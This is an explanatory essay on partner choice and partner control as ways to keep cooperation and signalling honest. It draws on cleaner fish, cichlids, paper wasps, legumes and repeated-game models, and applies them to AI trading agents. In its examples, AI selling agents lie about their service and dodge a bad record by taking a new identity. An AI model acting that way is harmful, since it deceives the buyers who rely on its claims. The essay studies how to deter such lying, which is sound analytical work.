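# Partner choice and partner control as ways to keep AI agents honest

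## Choosing partners, punishing partners, and what makes a signal honest

Partner choice and partner control are two ways to keep a cooperative partner from cheating. In partner choice, individuals select, avoid or leave partners, so cheats lose future dealings. In partner control, an individual stays with the same partner and changes what that partner gains through reward, retaliation or a penalty. Biologists developed the distinction to explain why so many animals, plants and microbes that could exploit one another do not. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task on someone's behalf with little supervision, can use both methods when they trade and exchange information with one another.

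Suppose a buying agent is renting computer storage for a company, and another firm's selling agent writes that it returns any file within a second. The buyer signs up, but the files take a minute. The buying agent can leave for another seller, or it can keep the seller and penalize the lie, for instance by withholding part of the payment. It can also stay and pay in full but stop believing what the seller writes. A "lie" here is a false message that leads the receiver to act in the sender's favour, whether or not the program intends anything. How well each response keeps later messages true depends on what the lie earned, how often buyers find out, what the seller then loses, and who bears the burden of imposing that loss.

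### Honest signals and cheap talk

A signal counts as honest here if it is reliable enough that receivers gain, on average, by acting on it, which allows for some lying. If a buyer gains 6 by acting on a seller's true claim and loses 4 by acting on a false one, it gains on average as long as more than 40 per cent of claims are true. Below that share, the buyer does better to ignore every claim, so honest sellers lose their customers too.

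Something has to keep the share of true claims above the line. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) gives the general condition for this. Signalling must be worth the cost for honest senders but not for dishonest ones. The cost can differ between senders. A strong fighter is less likely to be injured in a fight than a weak one, so picking fights reveals strength. The benefit can also differ, since a hungry chick gains more than a full one from the food that begging brings. The paper also includes a mathematical model in which costly help works as a signal. The recipient decides whether to trust the helper with something further. A helper with a stake in the recipient's welfare will repay that trust and still gain overall, despite the cost of helping. For a helper with no such stake, helping costs more than betraying the trust would bring in. By similar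 reasoning, a costly apology is more credible than cheap talk, which costs nothing to send and binds nobody.

Much of what software agents write to one another is cheap talk. A selling agent can write "one second" just as easily whether the claim is true or false, so buyers cannot tell honest sellers from liars by the message alone. Any difference in consequences has to come later, from what receivers do when they find out whether the claim was true. Partner choice and partner control are two ways to create that difference.

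### From repeated games to markets

The older line of theory starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In a common version, both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who care only about their own earnings end up with 1 each, though both would have earned 3 by cooperating. In the storage example, the seller defects by misdescribing the service and the buyer by not paying for it.

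In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton analysed what happens when the same two players keep meeting. A simple strategy called tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, emerged as a cooperative solution. With the payoffs above, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 once and 1 from then on, while a player who always cooperates earns 3 every time. If *w* is the chance that another round follows, steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − *w*) in total and steady defection earns 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so cooperation earns more once *w* exceeds one half. A player who defects every other round earns 5 and 0 in turn, which is worse than steady cooperation once *w* exceeds two thirds. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation because, as Bshary and Bronstein (2011) put it in *A General Scheme to Predict Partner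 Control Mechanisms in Pairwise Cooperative Interactions*, only cooperative behaviour earns a reward in the next round.

All this assumes that the players cannot go elsewhere. Bull and Rice (1991), in *Distinguishing mechanisms for the evolution of co-operation*, separated cases where this assumption holds from some where it does not matter. In their "partner-fidelity" model, partners meet repeatedly and can penalise each other in later rounds. In their "partner-choice" model, partners meet only once, but one of them can reward cooperative partners over uncooperative ones before any exploitation occurs. Their possible examples were yucca plants and fig trees. The insects that pollinate these plants also lay eggs in the flowers, and their larvae eat the seeds.

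Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, built a theory of supply and demand on partner choice and explained it with two invented species. A snake, the "boa constructor", guards a nest in the desert. A "shadowbird" lays its own eggs there and shades both clutches with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird, and six with a long-tailed one. The bird could lay six eggs if growing a tail took no resources, but a short tail reduces that by the equivalent of one egg and a long tail by three. When only one bird is available, the snake gains by accepting it even if its tail is short, because four eggs survive instead of two. The bird therefore does best with a short tail.

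If there is a second bird, the snake can choose whichever has the longer tail. Each bird now does better with a long tail regardless of what its rival grows, so both grow one. The birds are now in a prisoner's dilemma of their own. With equal tails, each has an even chance of being chosen, so each averages two eggs if both tails are short and none if both are long. The snake gets its six eggs without punishing anyone. The second bird changed the snake's outside option, which is what a party can get elsewhere if it ends the present partnership.

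Choosers can see a tail directly, though, and Noë and Hammerstein deliberately left cheating out of their model. In their results, choosiness raises quality when candidates are plentiful and comparing them takes little effort. When comparing takes a lot of effort, there is also a second stable outcome, in which choosers accept almost anything and quality stays low.

When partners can cheat, the option to leave strengthens whichever side has it. A victim can punish a cheat by replacing it, but a cheat can also move on to a new victim before the old one retaliates. Noë and Hammerstein found both effects in earlier models that let players switch partners.

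Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, firmly favor partner choice as the kind of model that fits nature better. They list proposed cases of cooperation through repeated games that later researchers questioned, including coalitions of male baboons and blood-sharing in vampire bats, and they report steadily growing support for models with choice and switching. They founded the market approach, so their verdict is not neutral, but they acknowledge that some more promising examples of reciprocity have been found.

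### Where choice ends and control begins

The line between partner choice and partner control is not settled. Hammerstein and Noë write that partner choice is "not an alternative to partner control". For the partner left behind, desertion has much the same effect as a defection in a repeated game. They describe the older models as control models without outside options, and market theory as an extension of them. They also class host sanctions, in which a large organism eliminates small partners that fail to deliver, as partner choice.

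One of the main examples is the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which houses luminous bacteria in a light organ and uses their glow to hide its silhouette from predators below. The squid expels 90 to 95 per cent of the bacteria every day. It also selectively removes those that don't glow, by a mechanism that biologists do not yet fully understand.

Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, instead distinguish choice from sanctions by timing. They use "choice" for what happens before a relationship begins and "sanctions" for what happens once it is under way, and they call the broader use of "partner choice" confusing. Peas and other legumes house soil bacteria in root nodules and feed them carbon in return for nitrogen. The team gave pea plants two strains, identical except that one lacked a working gene for fixing nitrogen, in ratios from 1:10 to 10:1.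 The non-fixing strain colonised nodules in proportion to its share of the mixture, so the plants did not screen the bacteria at entry. But its nodules then grew to less than half the area of the productive strain's. Westhoek and colleagues argue that screening in advance is open to dishonest signals, whereas cutting supplies responds to what the partner delivers. Similarly, the storage buyer can read the seller's description or time the files.

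Bshary and Bronstein use "partner control" in yet another way, to mean any retaliatory action that enforces cooperation, including partner switching. Switching is expected when the exploitable party can reach other partners, and punishment when it cannot and the same two partners will meet again.

*Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* (Shou, 2015) describes another dispute, over figs, yuccas and legumes. Some biologists think all these plants choose their partners, while others see feedback, in which a cheat suffers merely because the partner it harmed is doing badly. A yucca drops flowers that hold too many moth larvae, but it also drops flowers that experimenters have damaged, which looks less like a response to cheating. Shou argues that both camps can be right at different levels. Choice operates at the level of the whole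 plant, which selects among the partners living in it, and feedback operates at the level of the single flower, which survives or dies with the larvae inside it.

Recent work on peas makes it even harder to separate partner choice from partner control. In *Managing Friends and Foes*, productive nodules were 21 per cent larger than unproductive ones when each plant had only one strain. When a plant had both, its productive nodules grew 35 per cent larger than in single-strain plants and its unproductive ones 20 per cent smaller. The plant therefore penalised a poor partner more when it had an alternative. Underwood and Poole (2026) also found that the penalty depends on the alternatives. In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, peas set the penalty by comparing nodules across the whole root system. The nodules of a mediocre strain grew larger as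 that strain took over more of the roots, so a poor partner can escape the penalty when most of the others are poor too.

Comparing cases still requires a working rule. A mechanism is partner choice if the penalty for cheating is losing dealings with others. It is partner control if the cheat's payoff changes in some other way, or changes within a relationship that continues. A squid that expels bacteria that don't glow is using partner choice, while a pea plant that keeps a nodule but underfeeds it is using partner control. A bad rating is a form of choice because it works by turning future partners away. A fine or a forfeited deposit is a form of control. Disbelieving a particular liar is also control, since the dealings continue but the liar gains less from what it says. Disbelieving all sellers doesn't discourage lying, because honest sellers lose just as much as liars.

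The rule is close to the usage in *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015), which describes partner control as punishment aimed at changing behaviour and partner choice as ostracism aimed at avoiding further contact. Those definitions depend on the aim of the response, but it is easier to classify responses by their effect on the cheat when dealing with plants and programs, whose aims are obscure or absent.

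### When a lie stops paying

A rough yardstick helps in comparing fish, auction sites and software. It is a simplification made for that purpose, and none of the works cited here proposes it. Let *g* be what a lie gains the sender and *p* the probability that the receiver catches it. Partner choice deters the lie if

*p* × (value of staying − value of starting again) > *g*

and partner control deters it if

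*p* × penalty > *g*.

The value of staying is what the liar could still expect to earn from its present partner. For a seller that expects ten more deals at 2 each, staying is worth 20. If the buyer leaves and it costs the seller 5 to find a new customer and win their trust, starting again is worth 15. In this example, a lie gains the seller 4, the buyer catches half of all lies, and the penalty under partner control is 10.

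With these numbers, a liar's expected loss under partner choice is 0.5 × (20 − 15) = 2.5, which is less than the 4 gained by lying. Under partner control, the expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than the gain. For partner choice to deter lying at this detection rate, starting again would have to be worth less than 12. If it is still worth 15, buyers would have to catch more than 80 per cent of lies, compared with just over 40 per cent under partner control.

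Partner choice is weak when sellers can escape a bad record by returning under a new identity. This is called re-entry, and a program can often do it more cheaply than a shopkeeper can. If a new name is free and buyers treat newcomers as well as established sellers, starting again is worth the full 20, the same as keeping the old name, so even certain detection deters nothing. Buyers can restore the deterrent by giving newcomers worse terms. If a newcomer's prospects are worth only 8, the expected loss from a lie rises to 6 and lying is no longer worthwhile. But every honest newcomer then starts 12 behind an established seller.

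Partner control works only if someone can collect the penalty from a liar. An agent has nothing to seize if it holds no money and nobody can trace its operator. If buyers collect the penalty from one caught liar in four, the expected loss in the example drops from 5 to 1.25. Tit-for-tat retaliation fails for a related reason, since it needs a partner who is still there in the next round. One remedy is to take the money beforehand through a warrant, a deposit that a seller attaches to a claim and forfeits if someone shows the claim to be false.

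Using a single *p* for both mechanisms favours control, because a buyer can leave on suspicion alone, while whoever orders a penalty will usually want proof. If suspicion catches 90 per cent of lies and proof succeeds for only 30 per cent, the result reverses, with an expected loss from lying of 4.5 under choice and 3 under control. Mistaken penalties also weaken control. If proof succeeds half the time, as before, but the same procedure also penalises honest sellers in one deal out of five, an honest seller faces an expected penalty of 2. Lying then adds only 3 to that penalty, which is less than the gain of 4.

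The two inequalities also leave out what the enforcer loses by enforcing. Leaving a partner usually benefits the one who leaves, provided there is a better option; the snake with a single applicant has to take the short tail. Bshary and Bronstein distinguish sanctions from punishment by their immediate effect on the enforcer. A yucca that drops an overloaded flower is imposing a sanction, because it saves resources for better flowers and the harm to the moth is a by-product. Punishment lowers the punisher's own payoff along with the target's, and the punisher recovers its loss only if the target later treats it better. A buyer that will never meet the seller again therefore gets nothing back for punishing it. Other buyers may benefit if the seller reforms, but each would rather let someone else punish the seller and bear the loss, which is known as second-order free riding.

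### Deterrence and sorting

The yardstick measures deterrence, or whether a sender that responds to payoffs stops lying. Partner choice also produces sorting, in which honest parties end up dealing mostly with one another whether or not any liar reforms.

Suppose that 40 per cent of sellers lie in every deal and the rest never lie. Each buyer starts with a random seller, catches half of the lies it is told, and after catching one leaves and picks again at random. Honest sellers can serve any number of customers. After one round, the share of buyers with a liar falls from 40 to 28 per cent, made up of the 20 per cent who missed the lie and the 8 per cent who left one liar and picked another. After three rounds the share is below 14 per cent, although the liars still lie in every deal.

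Free re-entry ruins deterrence by choice but does much less damage here. A buyer that has found an honest seller stays put, so a liar with a new name can reach only buyers who are still searching. But those buyers are as likely to meet a liar as before, and a steady supply of new buyers can keep liars in business indefinitely. Where parties deal only once, nobody has a good partner to stay with, so sorting requires reputation, a record of past conduct that possible future partners can see. A new name then becomes useful to liars again.

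Over evolutionary time, sorting can make cheats rarer. Shou describes partner choice as isolating cheats in groups without cooperators, where individuals reproduce less. *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* likewise treats partner choice as one route to positive assortment, the tendency of cooperators to end up with cooperators. Even in biology, isolation does not always lead to decline. Westhoek and colleagues note that a pea plant gains from sanctions as soon as they save it resources, but the effect on the bacteria's reproduction is harder to establish. Experiments that stopped nodules from fixing nitrogen by surrounding them with argon gas found lower bacterial fitness, but one with a non-fixing mutant in soybean found no such reduction in nodules up to five weeks old. With AI agents, removing cheats depends on people, since a selling program that loses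 customers can keep lying to the rest until its operator retrains or retires it.

The rate of lying in a market can therefore fall even if no seller becomes more honest. In the example, lies per deal across the market fall by about two thirds in three rounds, while each liar lies as often per deal as before. A transaction log that omits the sellers' identities would look the same if two thirds of the liars had reformed. To detect deterrence, a researcher has to follow the same sellers, or comparable ones, with and without the threat.

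## Animals that cheat or signal falsely: cleaner fish, cichlids and paper wasps

The cleaner wrasse (*Labroides dimidiatus*) is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. Each cleaner keeps to a few cubic metres of reef, called its cleaning station, and its "clients" swim there for inspection. A cleaner can carry out more than 2,000 inspections a day and eat about 1,200 parasites. But it prefers to eat the mucus that protects a client's skin, which harms the client. *The Ubiquitous Influence of Partner Choice* (Bshary and Noë, 2003) describes an experiment that offered cleaners prawns and an anaesthetised surgeonfish without parasites. Most of the cleaners scraped the surgeonfish instead of eating the prawns.

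Clients jolt when a cleaner bites them, so both the victim and a watching diver can tell when a cleaner cheats, and the yardstick's *p* is close to 1. Most clients cannot cheat in return. About 85 per cent of client species graze or eat plankton, and a plankton-eater cannot retaliate with anything like the cleaner's bite. That rules out tit-for-tat, but a client can still swim away or chase the cleaner.

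### Leaving and chasing on the reef

How a client fish responds when a cleaner bites it depends largely on where the client lives. Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, start from field observations that Bshary and colleagues published in 2002. Clients that range over several cleaning stations flee after a bite and go elsewhere for their next inspection. Resident clients, whose small territories contain only one station, chase the cleaner.

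On reefs in the Egyptian Red Sea, Bshary and Noë found that long-nosed parrotfish, which have a choice of stations, returned to the same cleaner in 65 per cent of cases if the last inspection had ended without conflict. If the cleaner had bitten them, they went to a different one about 90 per cent of the time. Among resident clients, chasing made up more than 60 per cent of responses to cheating. A chase ended the inspection in 95 per cent of 195 observations, so the client missed some cleaning as well as spending effort on the chase. When the same two fish met again, usually a few minutes later, the cleaner cheated much less, and the median client species jolted 0 times per 100 seconds, compared with about 5 on average.

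Chasing the cleaner benefits the client only if the cleaner associates the chase with that client. Bshary and Grutter cite experimental evidence that cleaners recognise individual clients. A resident that chases can therefore benefit at its own next inspection, without relying on other clients to punish the cleaner.

### Feeding plates that flee or chase

Observations like these cannot show that the chase caused the improvement, since a cleaner might bite less after any interruption. Bshary and Grutter therefore replaced the clients with plastic plates on a lever. Each plate held seven pieces of prawn to represent mucus and seven pieces of fish-flake mixture to represent parasites. In a first test, all 24 cleaners preferred prawn, which made up 91 per cent of the first seven items they ate.

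The researchers then split the cleaners into three groups of eight and gave each fish six training trials. For the control group, the plate stayed still whatever the fish ate. For the second group, the experimenter pulled the plate away as soon as the cleaner ate prawn and put it back after a minute. If the cleaner then ate prawn again, the experimenter removed the plate until the next trial. For the third group, the experimenter used the plate to chase the cleaner around the tank for a second or two after it ate prawn. Eating flakes had no bad consequences in any group.

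In the final test the plate did not respond, so every fish could have eaten the prawn first. The control fish did, and their preference for prawn rose from 92 to 100 per cent. Both other groups ate significantly less prawn than they had at the start. The fish learned within six trials to eat against their preference, whether the plate fled or chased.

The result is clear for fleeing but slightly less clear for chasing, because the experimenter also removed the chasing plate after the second piece of prawn. Those fish were chased and also lost access to food, though later than the fish with the fleeing plate. With eight fish in a group and no direct comparison between the two treatments, the experiment can't show which had the stronger effect. The experimenter also kept returning the fleeing plate to the same cleaner, whereas a parrotfish that flees goes to another cleaner to have its parasites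 removed.

This experiment tests honest service rather than honest signalling, because a cleaner sends the client no message about what it will eat. The finding that also applies to signalling is that a cheat that learns from consequences can reform under either threat.

### What clients gain from having a choice

Market theory predicts that resident clients must put up with more cheating than choosy clients, which can visit other cleaners. Residents did jolt more often on average, but small residents also jolted more than large ones. When Bshary and Noë compared only species of similar size, the difference between residents and choosy clients was no longer significant. They conclude that chasing a cleaner that cheats works about as well as switching to another. Predators jolted less than either group, with a median of zero, whether or not they had other cleaners to visit. This is probably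 because they can eat a cleaner that bites them.

Choice does affect other parts of the service. When a resident and a choosy client, which can visit other cleaning stations, invited inspection at the same moment, the cleaner took the choosy one first in 65 of 66 cases. Cleaners also left a resident for a choosy client 51 times, and left a choosy client for a resident only once. A resident that has to wait will still be there later, but a choosy client may not. A choosy client is also spared the effort of chasing the cleaner, although it has to swim to another station.

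A client benefits little from having other cleaners nearby if it cannot leave freely. Some choosy species visit cleaners in large schools, and a fish in a school stays as long as the others stay. In unpublished observations that Bshary and Noë report, these fish jolted about 20 times per 100 seconds, compared with about 5 times for members of the same species that came alone.

Clients also watch how a cleaner treats others. After seeing an inspection go well, they almost always invited the cleaner to inspect them too, but after seeing one end in conflict they did so only 15 per cent of the time (both figures are medians). A cleaner can therefore lose several clients with one bite, which is how reputation strengthens partner choice. Cleaners seem to respond to this risk. In 15 of 16 client species, the fish under inspection jolted less when more choosy clients were looking on. With resident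 onlookers the pattern appeared in only 9 of 14 species, which could easily be chance. Residents can't go to another cleaner, so a cleaner risks less by biting in front of them. These data were also unpublished, and Bshary and Noë say the difference needs confirming.

Re-entry also has a counterpart among cleaner fish. When Bshary moved cleaners 200 to 400 metres along the coast, choosy clients treated them normally from the beginning, but resident clients chased them without visible provocation in 26 per cent of interactions and fled from them in 16 per cent (again medians). The newcomers did not bite the residents at first and spent time stroking them with their fins, which brings in no food. Some of this behaviour persisted a day later. A cleaner that moved to escape a bad record would have to go through this with every resident at the new station, but it could start afresh with the choosy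 clients, which weakens the choosy clients' threat to leave.

A client's departure can still hurt a cleaner that will never meet it again, because the cleaner loses the rest of its meal. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026) models a single inspection between strangers. The client gains less from each extra moment as its parasites disappear, and bites reduce that gain further. It leaves when staying is no longer worthwhile. The cleaner does not know how many parasites the client has. It does best by biting more at the start, when most clients still have much to gain, and less as they get closer to leaving.

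The team tested this in two species, the ordinary cleaner wrasse and a relative, *Labroides bicolor*, that roves over large areas, so that clients cannot easily find or avoid a particular individual. In both species, more time passed between a client's first and second jolts than between the start of the inspection and the first jolt, by 38 per cent in the ordinary cleaner and 88 per cent in the rover. In a laboratory experiment with plates, cleaners also ate more flakes before their second piece of prawn than before their first. The client's power to end a meeting therefore restrains cheating even without repeated dealings. Future dealings still affect how much cleaners cheat, since the rover cheats more than the ordinary cleaner, which is territorial. The rover also cheats less in the core of its range, where it is more likely to meet the same client again soon.

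Whether a cleaner cheats also depends on how tempting the mucus is. In *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (2025), well-fed cleaners gave real clients better service than hungry ones did. In tests with plates, the well-fed fish ate against their preference only when the temptation was low, and cheated when it was high. The temptation is *g* in the yardstick, and a threat that deters cheating for a small gain can fail when the gain is larger.

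### False stripes in a cichlid

A false signal works because the receiver does not yet know that it is false, whereas a client feels a cleaner fish's bite immediately. Researchers could falsify a signal themselves in the Princess of Burundi cichlid (*Neolamprologus brichardi*), from Lake Tanganyika. These fish live in groups with one breeding pair and up to 25 helpers in a strict hierarchy. Each fish has a black stripe across the side of its face, which it can darken or lighten within seconds by moving pigment inside its skin cells.

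Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017), in *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, first had 20 pairs of fish, matched for sex and size, fight over a territory to find out what the stripe means. Afterwards the winners had dark stripes and the losers had pale ones. How dark a fish's stripe was at the start did not predict whether it would win, so the stripe seems to show whether a fish is currently willing to fight, not how strong it is. Moving pigment takes almost no energy, so a fish that had given up could in principle keep its stripe dark.

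The researchers then artificially darkened or lightened the stripes, or gave the fish a sham treatment that left the stripe unchanged, as a control. Each fish received two of the three treatments and faced a mirror after each. Its reflection served as an opponent with exactly the same size and stripe, positioned to look like a territory owner. Reflections with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as those of control fish, and reflections with paled stripes received 1.5 times as much. The fish also attacked darkened stripes sooner, but the difference in timing for paled stripes was small and could have been due to chance.

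The aggression towards pale stripes rules out some simple explanations of the result. If a dark stripe merely provoked opponents, the palest fish should have received the least aggression, and if it merely frightened them, the darkest fish should have. The control fish received the least, so opponents seem to react to a wrong stripe, whether it is too dark or too pale.

Punishing false signals also keeps the pale stripe reliable as a sign that a fish has given up. If fish still ready to fight could display it without risk, they could get close to a rival or lure it into a contest it would otherwise avoid. Rivals would then have to treat every pale fish as a possible threat, and would no longer leave alone those that had really given up. Bachmann and colleagues call fish that understate their readiness to fight "Trojans" and those that exaggerate it "bluffers". If receivers punished only bluffers,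 the dark stripe would stay reliable but the pale one might not.

This is partner control because the fish keep living near one another and attacks change the liar's payoff. But the evidence has limits. The altered stripes were darker or paler than any in the control group, so some of the aggression may have been a response to a strange face. A reflection also matches every move of the fish in front of it, which no real opponent does. The fish could not correct their altered stripes, so the experiment measured the penalty for a false signal but did not test whether the penalty makes fish signal truthfully.

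The stripe also bears on an old dispute about whether a signal must burden its sender to be honest. According to the "handicap principle", it must, because only strong individuals can then bear the burden. In later models, honest senders need not bear any burden, provided that a liar would lose by sending the same signal. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the two ideas on 196 students in Budapest. "High-quality" and "low-quality" senders both tried to win a prize of 1,200 forints from a receiver, who wanted to give it only to the high-quality ones. In the conditions meant to produce honesty, switching to the stronger signal cost a low-quality sender 1,500 forints, more than the prize, and a high-quality sender only 200. This difference affected reliability much more than the amount honest senders paid did. Honesty was very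 high even when high-quality senders earned money by sending the strong signal. A stripe that takes little effort to display can therefore be reliable if attacks make it harmful only to the fish that misuse it.

### Painted faces in paper wasps

The best-known experiments on punishing false signals were done on a paper wasp, *Polistes dominulus*. Queens often start nests together and fight over rank, and the top queen lays most of the eggs. Their yellow faces have anywhere from no black markings to several wavy spots. Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, proposed that these markings are a badge of status. Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* reported that wasps with more "broken" patterns were larger and ranked higher. Tibbetts used model-aeroplane paint to make some faces more broken and others less so. Painting a third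 group without changing the pattern did not make fights worse. According to Discover Magazine, wasps with altered patterns suffered continued harassment, whether the paint overstated or understated their strength.

Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, suspected that a wasp detects a rival's false face by comparing it with how the rival fights. To test this, they altered face and behavior independently in queens from Michigan. They painted some queens with a face from the top quarter of the population, and gave some a chemical that acts like a wasp hormone, which made them behave more dominantly. Some queens received both treatments and some received neither. In each of 81 trials, one of these queens spent two hours with an untreated stranger of the same weight.

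Rivals were most aggressive towards queens with a strong face and ordinary behaviour, and these queens' rank was more likely to flip after one wasp had submitted. Queens with a strong face and matching behaviour received no more aggression than the controls. The rivals were therefore reacting to the mismatch between a strong face and weaker behaviour, rather than to the strong face or the paint alone.

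Understatement had milder consequences. Queens that fought harder than their faces suggested did not receive extra aggression, but their contests were more likely to end without either wasp submitting. In control trials, the wasps settled their ranks after 46 minutes on average. The effect of understatement here is weaker than both the harassment of understaters in the magazine's account of the earlier experiment and what Bachmann and colleagues found in cichlids.

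Tibbetts and Izzo also explain why a wasp would punish a bluffer. A wasp that meets a rival whose face signals strength but who behaves weakly can gain by fighting on, because it may win a rank that it would have given up had it trusted the signal. The punishment is a by-product of competing for rank. That removes the problem of second-order free riding, where individuals leave the punishing to others, because a wasp that doesn't fight loses its chance at the higher rank.

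The same self-interest limits how often wasps check. In brief encounters over things of little value, wasps go by a rival's face whether or not it is accurate. They test each other in longer contests or when more is at stake. A bluffer can therefore keep making small gains as long as it avoids contests where a rival would test it.

Studies in Europe, where the species is native, have challenged the claim that the facial pattern works as a badge. For *Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus* (2013), Green, Leadbeater and colleagues followed wild wasps in southern Spain through a nesting season. They used genetic tests to count the offspring of 252 queens in 38 shared nests, and recorded the offspring of 56 queens that nested alone. They also estimated rank and survival in smaller samples. Facial patterns were not related to number of offspring, rank or survival. Green and colleagues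 also cite an earlier experiment in Spain, which copied the method of an American study and found that wasps ignored the faces of rivals. For *Testing the signal value of clypeal black patterning in an Italian population* (2018), Branconi, Baracchi and colleagues placed odourless model wasps with different faces beside food and near the nests of lone queens. The models' faces made no difference to how wasps responded in either place.

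The European wasps may not use such a signal, and so would have nothing to enforce. Green and colleagues consider this possible, since facial patterns vary more in some populations than in others. But they also point out that in the American work, the link between face and body size changed from study to study, and the link between face and dominance changed from year to year. The experiment in Italy used models that could not fight, so it tested whether a face deters rivals, not what happens to a live wasp that bluffs. Tibbetts and Izzo's result stands for the wasps they tested, but it has not been shown to hold for the whole species.

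### How severe the penalty has to be

The wasp experiments inspired a computer model of how punishment affects lying over many generations. Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulated 3,000 agents in three castes of low, medium and high aggression. Each agent always signals either its true caste or a false one, and 85 per cent signal falsely at the start. In each round the program picks two agents at random. One of them decides whether to fight or flee, based on the other's signal and its own resources. Fleeing carries a small penalty. In a fight the higher caste wins, and if the castes are equal, the agent with more resources wins.

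Liars are penalised when they lose. In the harshest version, a winner from the top caste takes 75 per cent of an honest loser's resources and everything a liar has. Winners from the middle caste take 50 per cent from an honest loser and 75 per cent from a liar, and winners from the lowest caste take 25 and 50 per cent. The punisher therefore gains resources, as in the wasps. An agent that falls below a tenth of its original resources dies. The program replaces it with a new agent of the same caste, which copies the signalling habit of the richer of two randomly drawn members.

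After two million rounds under the harshest settings, lying had disappeared from the middle caste and almost disappeared from the other two. With all settings at half strength, lying still disappeared from the middle caste, but about a third of the top caste were liars at the end, and many liars remained in the lowest caste. At a tenth of full strength, the top caste lied as much as it had at the start.

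Part of the reason is probably that top-caste agents lose only to richer members of their own caste, so they seldom face the penalty. Severity also has an abrupt effect in this model, because a liar that loses to a top-caste agent dies at once under the full penalty but keeps half of what it has under a half-strength one.

Clark and Kimbrough's comparison of harsh and mild punishment does not isolate the effect of the penalty, though, because they scaled it together with the agents' starting resources and the amounts lost by fleeing agents and honest losers. At full strength, an average of more than 10,000 top-caste agents died per run, compared with one at a tenth of full strength. Since habits change only when an agent dies, lying had almost no chance to decline in the milder condition, whether or not it benefited the liars.

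The program also changes only the resources of the agent that decides whether to fight, so an agent that bluffs gains nothing directly by scaring an opponent away. The model is better evidence about how quickly different penalties weed out liars than about how large a penalty must be to outweigh the gain from a lie. The agents also don't learn. Each one lies or tells the truth for life, so lying declines only because liars die and honest agents replace them.

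### False alarms that nobody believes

Plants cannot leave their neighbours or chase them. Fungi connect many plants underground and give them minerals in exchange for carbon from their sugars. When caterpillars attack a tomato plant, other tomato plants on the same fungal network produce more defensive enzymes. Some researchers have interpreted this as a response to a warning from the attacked plant. In *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, Scott, Kiers and West (2025) used a mathematical model to investigate whether such warnings could evolve.

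In the model, a plant under attack loses *d*. At some further loss to itself, it can send an alarm that lets its neighbours prepare, and each neighbour that prepares loses *s*, which is less than *d*. A true alarm therefore helps the neighbours. But they compete with the sender for space and light, so natural selection removes true alarms. In the basic model, this happens even when the neighbours are relatives, because relatives that stay close also compete with one another.

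The fungus, by contrast, gets more carbon from healthy plants, so it can gain by detecting an attack on one plant and warning the rest. It never gains from a false alarm, which would weaken the plants that supply its carbon, and nobody has to enforce honesty on a sender that depends in this way on the receiver doing well.

A plant can gain from a false alarm because its competitors waste resources on defence, so selection can favour false alarms for a while. But selection also favours neighbours that respond less to alarms. Once they ignore them, the sender is spending resources on a signal that does nothing, and false alarms die out without any plant leaving or punishing the sender. This depends on the alarm taking resources to make, because a sender whose signals take none has no such reason to stop when nobody believes them.

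Receivers lose nothing by disbelieving alarms except the benefit of any true warning. As with a seller's claims, responding is worthwhile only if enough of the alarms are true. Leaving aside competition among the neighbours, a plant that responds saves *d* − *s* when the alarm is true and wastes *s* when it is false, so the share of true alarms must be above *s*/*d*.

An animal can therefore get away with false signals if it does not send them too often. Scott and colleagues give the example of the fork-tailed drongo, an African bird that calls when a predator approaches, which sends meerkats running for cover. Sometimes the drongo calls when there is no predator and steals the food the meerkats have dropped. The meerkats keep responding because one that ignores a real alarm could die, while one that responds to a false alarm loses only a meal.

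## A model of repeated dealings in which cheats can leave

A cleaner fish that bites a client stays at its station, so the client decides whether the two meet again. In a market, the cheat can also leave. Noë and Hammerstein noticed that the option to leave helps both victims and cheats, but did not establish which it helps more. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) compares how much cooperation evolves in the same game with and without the option to leave.

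The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner a benefit *b*. If *b* is 3, two cooperators earn 2 each per round and two defectors earn nothing. A lone defector earns 3 while its victim loses 1. After each round, the pair splits up at random with probability 1 − δ, so δ has the same role as *w* in the tit-for-tat example. Either player can also choose to leave. Everyone without a partner is paired at random before the next round, and nobody knows what a new partner did before.

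A cheat in this game is as well off as a seller that can change its name for free. In *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Berker and Conitzer (2024) consider this situation especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which may be able to hide their identities more easily than people can.

### Why cooperation cannot start at once

Suppose everyone cooperates from the first round of every partnership. A player can defect in the first round, leave before its victim can retaliate, and do the same to another trusting partner. It earns *b* in every round while the others earn *b* − 1 (3 against 2 when *b* = 3), so cheating always earns more.

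The game therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the first round. An equilibrium is a state in which no player could earn more by behaving differently. Tit-for-tat fails because it starts by cooperating.

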